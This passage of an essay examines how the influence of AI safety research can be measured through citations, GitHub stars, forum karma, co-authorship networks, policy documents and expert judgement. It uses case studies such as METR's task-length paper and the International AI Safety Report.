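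Safety's lead over other AI research is also hard to interpret. ETO defines safety very broadly, and its most prominent research clusters include algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). A few highly cited papers on those subjects could raise the average even if work on deceptive AI was hardly cited. The figures also do not separate reviewed articles from unreviewed ones, so they cannot show whether venue matters.

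### Code and GitHub stars

Researchers can use a paper's code without citing the paper. GitHub shows how many users have starred a project, which is a way of bookmarking it. These users may include engineers at companies who rarely write papers. But starring takes one click and doesn't prove that anyone ran the code, and people sell fake stars. Conceptual work usually has no code, so stars can't measure its influence.

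*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared stars with citations for research on the safety of language models. It covered 31 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and 382 other papers, all from between November 2022 and November 2024. Their subjects were jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and hallucination (confident false statements).

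One might expect benchmarks to be more influential, since other researchers need them for their own experiments. Chu and colleagues' results are easiest to read as the chance that a randomly chosen benchmark paper beats a randomly chosen other paper, with a tie counting as half a win:

| Measure | Chance that the benchmark is ahead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | 67% | 58–77% |
| GitHub stars per day | 65% | 55–75% |
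| Citations | 57% | 47–66% |
| Citations per day | 56% | 46–66% |
| Number of scientific fields citing the paper | 53% | 43–62% |

Benchmarks led clearly on both measures of stars, but not on any of the three citation measures. Chu and colleagues conclude that any difference in citations is small. The intervals don't quite support that, because they include leads about as large as the one benchmarks have in stars. The results also depend on the statistic used. The other papers usually had higher averages, even for stars, presumably because a few were extremely popular.

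The comparison of stars covers only papers with public code, which 87% of the benchmark papers and 44% of the others had. Counting papers without code as having no stars would increase the benchmarks' lead. All the papers appeared on four curated lists of safety research, so the study leaves out most papers that nobody noticed.

Among the benchmarks, stars per day and citations per day had a rank correlation of 0.47, so a benchmark can be popular with programmers without being especially well cited. Citations per day correlated more strongly, at 0.71, with the h-index of the paper's most-cited author. Benchmarks whose code the researchers could run had more citations per day than those without public code, but tidier code was not associated with more citations.

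Chu and colleagues also tested whether a benchmark's publication status was related to its citations. The plots suggested a difference, but it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). With only 31 benchmarks, the test could have missed a considerable effect of venue.

### Forum votes and the LessWrong review

Forum votes cover work that citation databases miss, but they mostly measure how much the first readers liked it. On LessWrong, an established user's vote counts for more than a newcomer's, so a post with 200 karma (its net score) has had far fewer than 200 voters. Scores also depend on how many people were using the site the week the post appeared. A fair comparison would use posts from the same forum and the same few months.

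Authors can ask friends to vote for their posts, although moderators watch for this. A more common problem is probably that short posts on a popular controversy get more votes than a long proof, because more people can read them.

LessWrong tries to correct for early enthusiasm with an annual review. Each December since 2019, members have looked back at posts from the previous calendar year. They nominate and review posts, then vote with a limited budget of points, where a stronger vote uses up disproportionately more of the budget. Posts have roughly one to two years to prove useful before the vote.

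The delay before LessWrong's annual review makes it a better measure of lasting influence than karma. But its voters are still LessWrong users, and they vote on how valuable a post is rather than how much influence it had. The review also covers little work published elsewhere. One year the organisers let people nominate research that had not appeared on LessWrong, but they hardly advertised the option.

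An alignment researcher discussing the review on LessWrong doubted it would find technical mistakes. He thought forum commenters mostly debate whether a line of research is worth pursuing and seldom examine its details, and that many don't know enough machine learning to do so. Another commenter replied that reviewers don't need to be better than the author to be useful, as long as they make different mistakes. One user wanted the Alignment Forum to rank posts by reviewers' ratings and by how many later posts link to them. Counting links would give forum posts something like a citation record, though authors could inflate it by linking to their own work.

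### Networks of authors and citations

A plain citation count treats every citation as equal. It also gives a work no credit when others cite a later paper in its place, as researchers may do when they cite an ICML experiment for an idea that began on the Alignment Forum. A citation network can recover some of that credit. One well-known method, PageRank, gives paper *i* the score

$$s_i=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{j\to i}\frac{s_j}{k_j}$$

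where the sum covers every paper *j* that cites *i*, *k*ⱼ is the number of works in *j*'s reference list, *N* is the number of papers in the network, and *d* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much citations matter. A citation counts for more if it comes from a paper that is itself influential and has a short reference list. If the ICML paper cites the forum series and a hundred papers cite the ICML paper, some of the credit passes back to the series. This works only if the series is in the database. The method also favours older papers, and groups of authors who cite one another can raise their scores.

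Co-authorship networks show who works with whom. They can suggest which communities an idea is likely to reach, but do not show that anyone used it. Roytburg and Miller built one from safety and ethics papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They then removed everyone with only one paper, leaving 4,564 authors.

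Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. If people in two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random, about half of collaborations would be within a group. The links between the groups also depended on very few people. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a group rose to 89.7%.

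The 83.1% figure may exaggerate the divide, because 51% of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also report separate shares for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%). These match the overall figure exactly if every collaboration counted was between two people who were each labelled as either safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out the authors who used keywords from both lists or assigned each of them to one field. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the two fields.

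### Expert judgement

Experts can report influence that databases don't record, such as a paper that persuaded them to abandon a project. They can also tell whether a citation matters. But they remember recent and famous work best, they may favor friends over rivals, and the choice of experts can strongly affect the results.

Averaging the opinions of alignment researchers can be particularly misleading. The researcher who doubted LessWrong's review pointed out that the field's main groups disagree about whether one another's work makes any progress. If four experts rate a work 9, 9, 1 and 1 out of 10, the average is 5, the same as if all four had rated it 5. But a work that half the field relies on may be far more influential than one that everybody finds mildly useful. It helps to ask experts what they did differently because of a work, since someone who thinks an idea is wrong may still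 have spent a year responding to it.

Expert opinion is also hard to collect. The same researcher gave most of his feedback on papers privately and guessed that writing it for the public would take about ten times as much effort. Another LessWrong user suggested using prediction markets to forecast papers' eventual impact and giving more weight to reviewers who forecast well. That would reward good judgement, but someone would still have to define impact, probably with one of the other measures, before the market could pay out.

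### METR's paper on task length

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) shows how these measures work in practice. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, proposed describing a system by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. The paper reported that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months for six years.

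*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) was submitted to arXiv on 18 March 2025 and revised twice, most recently in February 2026. NeurIPS published it as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). METR also put a summary on its website and on Substack, and people posted it on LessWrong and the EA Forum. A database may have separate records for these versions, so a citation count should include both titles and METR's web page.

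The versions also differ in content. The summary on Substack predicts AI agents that can do many software tasks that take people days or weeks "in under five years". The copy that Ben_West (2025), in *METR*, posted on the EA Forum predicts them "in under a decade". A database that correctly combines these versions will hide the difference.

Readers left records of their interest, with dates, on several sites. *METR (org)* on LessWrong lists posts about the organisation with their scores, and *METR (org)* on GreaterWrong, another website for reading LessWrong, has an earlier copy of the list. In December 2025, the user spicypete (2025) posted a link to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

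| Date | Place | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2025 | X, according to an EA Forum commenter | 2.8 million views |
| 18 April 2025 | LessWrong | 234 karma, 94 comments |
| 15 February 2026 | LessWrong | 242 karma, 106 comments |
| Date of count unknown | EA Forum | 122 karma |
| Posted 21 December 2025 | Hacker News | 247 points, 193 comments |

By April 2025, within a month of publication, the LessWrong post had about 97% of the karma it had in February 2026. The Hacker News link drew more comments in December 2025 than the LessWrong post had drawn in almost a year, but the LessWrong score barely reflected this later interest. Karma from LessWrong and the EA Forum is not comparable, because nearly the same summary scored twice as much on LessWrong.

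Posts responding to a paper are also evidence of its influence, although no citation database counts them. GreaterWrong's list includes three LessWrong posts that responded to the paper within about a month. One offered better graphs, one asked when the trend would let AI help with alignment research, and the third complained that people's reactions to the paper were "insane".

People also use the results without necessarily citing the paper. METR adds new AI models to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* from time to time and offers its data and code for download. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes the figures alongside other measures of AI progress. An analyst who takes a number from either page may cite the page or nothing.

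Votes can also bring a work more readers. A LessWrong podcast narrates every post that reaches 125 karma, including Stein-Perlman's *METR*, the LessWrong version of the summary. Posts just above and just below that threshold should be about equally good, so comparing how often people later linked to them could suggest how much the extra audience added. ICLR has no such cut-off, so its decisions do not allow as clean a comparison.

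Within about a day of the paper's release, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called it "probably the most important single piece of evidence about AGI timelines right now". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) He expected faster progress than the paper's trend implied. One of the paper's authors explained on LessWrong that the paper left out such forecasts because they seemed too speculative for academic work. Forum readers therefore saw an argument that readers of the conference version may have missed.

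However, none of these counts measures whether people understood the paper. One EA Forum commenter who had debated its implications at length admitted that the section defining the time horizon was "completely over my head". *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* says that later discussion often overlooked the differences between METR's tasks and real work, even though the paper described them. Epoch AI's short description calls a model's time horizon the longest task it can complete, which leaves out that the model fails half the time at that length.

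Influence is not evidence of reliability. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. Those tasks' topics were public, so an AI company could improve its result by training on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that METR's conclusion also rested on six years of earlier data and on similar trends in other datasets. A critic who cites METR's paper to make either criticism still adds to its citation count.

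By all of these measures, many people noticed the paper early. NeurIPS was not the reason, since the paper had millions of views nine months before the conference. Publication there may have persuaded some academics to take the paper more seriously, but none of these counts could measure that.

### How inclusion rules shape the findings

Studies of a whole field need a rule for which works to include, and the rule can determine much of the result. The 2016–2020 bibliography started from a list of 17 organisations that worked at least partly on the safety of transformative AI. A search for everything they had produced in traditional academic formats found about 360 items. The bibliography linked a paper to an organisation if an author worked there or the paper acknowledged funding from it. It divided each paper and its citations equally among the organisations linked to it.

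The compilers also collected about 570 other items, including older papers and some work by outsiders. Of the 358 web items in the collection, 161 were forum posts: 106 from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the EA Forum. The compilers said they had chosen web items more or less at random, and they left them out of their main analysis, so the bibliography cannot be used to compare forum posts with papers.

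The lists of most-cited papers depended heavily on which papers the compilers counted as part of the field. Papers that were only partly about transformative AI, such as those on self-driving cars, had larger audiences and could dominate the rankings. The compilers warned that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper, which is a poor guide to its importance. They also found fewer technical safety papers from 2020 than from 2019. They could not tell whether researchers had produced less because of the pandemic, moved to blog posts, or written papers that the compilers had not yet found. If researchers did move to blog posts, a count of traditional papers would show a decline even if the amount of research had not fallen.

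In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 instead of starting from a list of organisations. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the results from Scopus, a commercial index of mostly peer-reviewed work, looked relevant. The journals with the most papers on technical safety were *Expert Systems with Applications* (249), *IEEE Access* (237) and *Neurocomputing* (200). Common keywords included decision trees and fuzzy systems, older AI methods that seldom come up in alignment research. None of the eleven well-known safety works listed earlier appeared in those journals.

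Juric and colleagues acknowledged that a considerable amount of interesting safety research appears only in preprints, blogs and blog comments, which makes ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented. A reader who relied on their journal ranking would still get a skewed impression of where the field publishes.

*AI Safety for Everyone*, a 2025 review by Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, relied mainly on peer-reviewed research. It found a great deal of work on practical problems with current AI systems, and argued that people should not treat AI safety as mainly about existential risk. The review is good evidence that this practical work exists, but much weaker evidence of its share of the field, because researchers who worry about existential risk publish so much on forums and company websites. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's argument that a narrow definition of AI safety may put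 off researchers with other concerns does not depend on that share.

Roytburg and Miller left out arXiv preprints because they thought unreviewed papers might not represent the two communities well, wanted to avoid counting papers twice, and saw no practical way to find every relevant preprint without biasing the network. These are sensible reasons, but the resulting network shows only how people collaborate on conference papers. It also excludes authors with a single paper, so a safety researcher who wrote one conference paper and twenty forum posts would not appear in it.

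### Assessing one work

Someone who wants to assess a single work, such as a funder considering its author for a grant, could proceed as follows:

1. Decide whose behaviour the work might have changed, and by what date. A theorem may matter a great deal to twenty specialists and to nobody else.
2. List every version, with its title and the date it became public. Use the earliest date to calculate the work's age.
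3. Search at least two citation databases for every title on the same day. Remove duplicates, and write down the date. If a forum post or web page has no record, treat its citations as unknown and not as zero.
4. Choose about twenty works on the same subject from the same few months before looking at any of their counts. Include obscure ones. Report where the work ranks among them.
5. Read a random sample of the works that cite it, and note which ones use its methods or data, which criticise it and which only mention it. If 6 out of 30 build on it, the true share is probably between about 10% and 37%, which is enough to distinguish a foundation from a courtesy citation.
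6. Look for use that citations miss, such as code that other projects depend on, forum posts that respond to the work, course reading lists, and adoption by governments or AI developers.
7. Ask several experts from different research groups what they would have done differently if the work had never appeared. Include someone who thinks it is wrong.
8. Report the results separately. A single combined score would depend mostly on how much weight the assessor gave to each measure.

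When testing whether venue predicts influence, the people who read the citing works and interview the experts should, as far as possible, not know where the cited work appeared. Otherwise the venue's reputation may bias their judgement of the work's influence.

The whole procedure might take several days, so a funder with hundreds of applicants could not use it on every publication. The funder could instead ask each finalist to name their most influential work, reviewed or not, and assess only that.

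## Whether governments and AI developers give weight to peer review

Much of the research that reaches governments is not peer reviewed, which suggests that officials may not consider peer review essential. Supporters of peer review argue that officials need a prestigious venue as a sign of quality because they cannot judge the research themselves. The evidence mostly concerns what people show to officials, and less what officials act on. AI developers have less need of such a sign, because they employ people who can read a technical paper and test its method.

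### What policy researchers cite

Researchers who write about AI policy now routinely cite preprints. For *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) searched Web of Science, an index of formally published research, for papers from 2015 to 2024 that matched the keywords "AI" and "policy". They then counted how many cited at least one arXiv preprint. The figures below come from the study's tables, which its text sometimes contradicts.

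| Region | Papers, 2015–2024 | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6,252 | 2.8% | 31.4% | 28.5% | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| Europe | 6,079 | 4.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% | 40.9% | 38.4% |
| South Korea | 1,045 | 0% | 12.5% | 24.7% | 44.9% | 42.2% |

Suh and colleagues link the growth to the pandemic and the release of ChatGPT, but they ran no statistical tests. The biggest American jump, from 8.1% in 2017 to 31.4% in 2018, came before either event, and the share fell in all three regions in 2024.

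The percentages may also overstate the importance of preprints, because a paper with one preprint among sixty references counts as much as one that cites only preprints. The search terms may have caught technical papers unrelated to government, since a "policy" in machine learning is the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. Such papers cite arXiv heavily, and Suh and colleagues do not describe removing them.

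The study left out government documents, which is its main limitation as evidence of what officials use. It mentions that the US government's AI Risk Management Framework cites preprints and that the EU still relies heavily on reviewed work in its official texts, but it gives no count for either.

### What agencies receive

American agencies usually have to invite and consider public comments on a proposed rule before finalizing it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, all of which led to some government response. The commenters cited research articles 4,451 times, and 41.9% of those citations were to papers that were still preprints at the time.

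The share of preprints ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society groups. After adjusting for comment length and the habits of individual organisations, Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of commenter, including universities.

Commenters cited 921 different preprints, of which 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. An agency that read only peer-reviewed papers would therefore still not have read more than half of them. Some of the rest will eventually pass review, but others may never have been submitted to a journal or conference.

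Commenters presumably cite what they expect to persuade an agency, so their citation habits are weak evidence that agencies tolerate preprints, but no evidence that preprints persuade agencies as well as reviewed papers do. An agency may mention a comment without following it. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. The agencies may have mentioned those comments to protect themselves against lawsuits by showing that they had considered every argument.

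Political loyalty may matter more than venue. Another study that Tran and colleagues cite looked at the research used by congressional committees and think tanks aligned with each party, and found that only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides. If officials choose research mainly because it supports their position, publishing an unwelcome paper in a better journal will not make it much more useful to them.

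US policy favours reviewed science in principle. A 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, tells agencies to base decisions on research that is reproducible, transparent and subject to unbiased peer review. To find out whether agencies apply this to AI, someone could list the papers that commenters cited and check which ones agencies used to explain their final decisions. If agencies used reviewed papers more often than preprints on the same subject by similar authors, that would be decent evidence that they give weight to review.

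### How the International AI Safety Report chooses sources

Governments at a 2023 summit in Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report to get a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. Independent researchers write it, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its references therefore show what kinds of sources a government-backed body will accept.

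The first edition accepted unreviewed work openly. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an interim version, explained that the field was moving too fast for every source to be peer reviewed. The writers promised to use only high-quality sources, and gave six criteria:

- The work makes an original contribution that advances the field.
- It engages thoroughly with earlier research and interprets it accurately.
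- It discusses possible objections in good faith.
- It describes its methods clearly and examines the choice of methods critically.
- It states the limitations of its methods.
- It has been influential among scientists.

A preprint can meet all six criteria. They resemble the questions a good reviewer asks, except that the report's writers have to answer them themselves. The last criterion makes the references an awkward measure of influence, since a work may be cited because it was already influential.

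Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, draw on scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence published before December 2025. The report has 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing on its findings. Nobody seems to have published the share of preprints among them. The first 100 divide as follows, going by how the report lists each one:

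| Type of source | References |
|---|---|
| Preprints | 50 |
| Journal articles and conference papers | 23 |
| Company documents, reports from other organisations, web pages and similar sources | 27 |

The first 100 references are not a fair sample of the whole list. They support the opening explanation of how AI systems work, which includes a table of well-known models, so company documents are probably more common there than elsewhere. The share of preprints may also be a little too high, because the writers cite the arXiv copies of at least two papers that ICLR had accepted, one in 2015 and one in 2021. They apparently saw no need to find the conference versions.

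METR's paper on task length is also among the first 100 references. The writers list it as a METR report and link to arXiv. NeurIPS published the paper at the end of 2025, but the conference's prestige played no part in its inclusion in the government-backed report.

### A label for industry

Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk on "industry-affiliated references", meaning papers that a for-profit AI company published or that have more than half their authors at such companies. The asterisk alerts readers to who might benefit from a claim. Unreviewed sources have no such mark, so readers have to look up whether a source was peer reviewed.

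However, peer review seems to affect which references get an asterisk. None of the 23 journal articles and conference papers among the first 100 references has one. At least six of them should, because most of their authors worked for AI companies. These include OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which the report cites as a NeurIPS paper, and the Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Company papers that the report cites as arXiv preprints do get asterisks, including the one on knowledge distillation that NeurIPS reportedly rejected.

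The compilers may have assigned the label based on where each paper appeared, without checking who wrote it. If so, they were taking a shortcut, not judging that review had removed the conflict of interest. But a reader who trusts the labels will still think the InstructGPT paper came from outside the industry.

The report also had its own review, in which outside specialists read early drafts. The national nominees, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society groups then read a combined draft. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The report assesses their products, but its writers made the final decisions.

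Officials who read the Safety Report rely on this process and seldom have to decide whether to trust a particular preprint. They may well need someone to vouch for the research, but a panel that has read hundreds of papers can do that. The panel can also say that the evidence on a question is weak, which a journal cannot do by accepting one paper.

### Tracing adoption by AI developers

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card that describes the model's abilities, testing and safeguards. Many also have a safety framework, which sets out how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

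These documents can show several degrees of adoption. A developer may cite a paper as background, run the test the paper proposed, or promise to delay a release if the test goes badly. The promise is the strongest evidence of influence, provided the company keeps it. Comparing successive versions of a framework can show whether the company adopted an idea before or after a conference accepted the paper.

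Developers also use ideas without citing anyone. One example is the model card, a short standard description of a model's purpose and performance. Researchers, most of them at Google, proposed it in a paper at a 2019 conference on fairness and accountability. Google and the French company Mistral AI now publish model cards for their models, and a draft of the EU's AI Act referred to the proposal. Counting citations would miss most of this influence, because a company can publish a model card without mentioning the paper.

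"Model Cards for Model Reporting" is a peer-reviewed paper whose idea AI companies adopted, but most of its authors already worked for one of those companies. The same was true of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". Anyone tracing adoption should check whether a method spread to companies where its authors did not work, since only those companies might have learned of it through the publication venue.

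No one appears to have compared how system cards and safety frameworks use reviewed and unreviewed research. Such a study couldn't rely on citations alone, because a developer might adopt a safeguard because of an outside paper and not disclose it for security reasons, or cite a paper that had no effect on its plans.

### Patents and code

Patents and code repositories are easier to search. In *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) used both to follow 1,747 papers from 2015 to 2022. They selected papers whose abstracts closely matched one of 25 terms on subjects such as fairness and privacy. They took some of the terms from the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and added others on sustainability, governance and accountability. They then searched American patents for references to the papers, and used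 the website Papers With Code to find linked repositories on GitHub.

| Topic | Papers | Cited in a patent | Linked to a repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 557 | 27 (4.8%) | 264 (47.4%) |
| Privacy | 538 | 40 (7.4%) | 283 (52.6%) |
| Accountability | 318 | 9 (2.8%) | 132 (41.5%) |
| Explainability | 219 | 12 (5.5%) | 121 (55.3%) |
| Sustainability | 115 | 9 (7.8%) | 60 (52.2%) |
| All | 1,747 | 97 (5.6%) | 860 (49.2%) |

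The 97 papers with patent citations had 37% of the academic citations in the sample. Inventors and academics may value the same work, or people who write patents may find the papers that are already famous. A patent citation also does not show that a company sold anything based on the paper.

Septiandri and colleagues estimate that papers typically take about a year to reach a repository and more than eight years to reach a patent. The patent estimate is uncertain because even the oldest papers were only about eight years old when the data ended. Still, it suggests that patents are a poor way to judge recent safety research.

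The repository figures probably overstate adoption. The typical paper with any repository had just one, which may often have been the authors' own code. Septiandri and colleagues also deliberately added papers with public code to their collection, which raises the share of papers with a repository.

The study cannot show whether venue matters, because most of its papers came from highly ranked venues. It also excluded papers with fewer citations than years since publication, which removed much of the obscure work needed for a comparison. Its subject, responsible AI, only partly overlaps with the alignment research on forums.

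### DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*

DeepSeek posted a preprint on its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. That September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Nature Asia (2025) explains that the method improves a model's reasoning while reducing the human input needed for training. CGTN's *DeepSeek's R1 sets benchmark as first peer-reviewed major AI LLM* (2025) describes R1 as the first major language model to go through formal peer review.

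There is a good case for reviewing language models this way. Reviewers and forum commenters can both ask a company for details it left out, but only reviewers have an editor who can hold the paper back until the company provides those details.

Reviewers still cannot check some claims. According to CGTN, DeepSeek stressed that its method had worked without relying on competitors' outputs, but reviewers would need access to the training data to confirm this.

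Other researchers began trying to reproduce R1 before *Nature* published the paper. The Safety Report cites a long study of the model's reasoning that appeared in April 2025, five months before the journal publication. Developers needed only the preprint and the downloadable model, because they could run R1 and see how well it worked.

The review did not end the argument about R1 either. A later critique in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, by the same author as *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, examined the study's methods, ethics and scientific claims. Publication in *Nature* may have reassured some officials, but that would be hard to detect because R1 was already famous when the paper came out. Clearer evidence that peer review mattered would be a government body that ignored the preprint and changed its mind after the review, but no such case seems to be known.

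### Reputation as a substitute for venue

Companies seem to expect their names to carry weight with officials. In Tran and colleagues' study, 64.1% of businesses' citations to their own staff's research were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. This result is exploratory and based on only 117 citations by businesses, but it fits how AI companies publish. Academic readers also seem to respond to industry backing, since papers funded by Big Tech are cited more than others, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025).

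Officials will read a famous company's report, but they have good reason to discount what it says about the company's own safety. The Safety Report cites company system cards partly because nobody else can describe the companies' models in such detail. It marks the system cards with asterisks but leaves METR's paper unmarked because METR is a nonprofit. For claims about risk, a reputation for competence and independence probably matters more than fame, and may give officials much of the assurance that a journal's name would otherwise provide.

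Researchers without a well-known employer may still depend on the venue. One could test this by sorting the Safety Report's references by how well known the authors' institutions were at the time and comparing the share of peer-reviewed papers in each group. If most papers from little-known institutions were reviewed and most from well-known ones were not, officials and their advisers would seem to be using venue when they had no reputation to go on. The test would have to account for the possibility that little-known authors submit more of their work to conferences.
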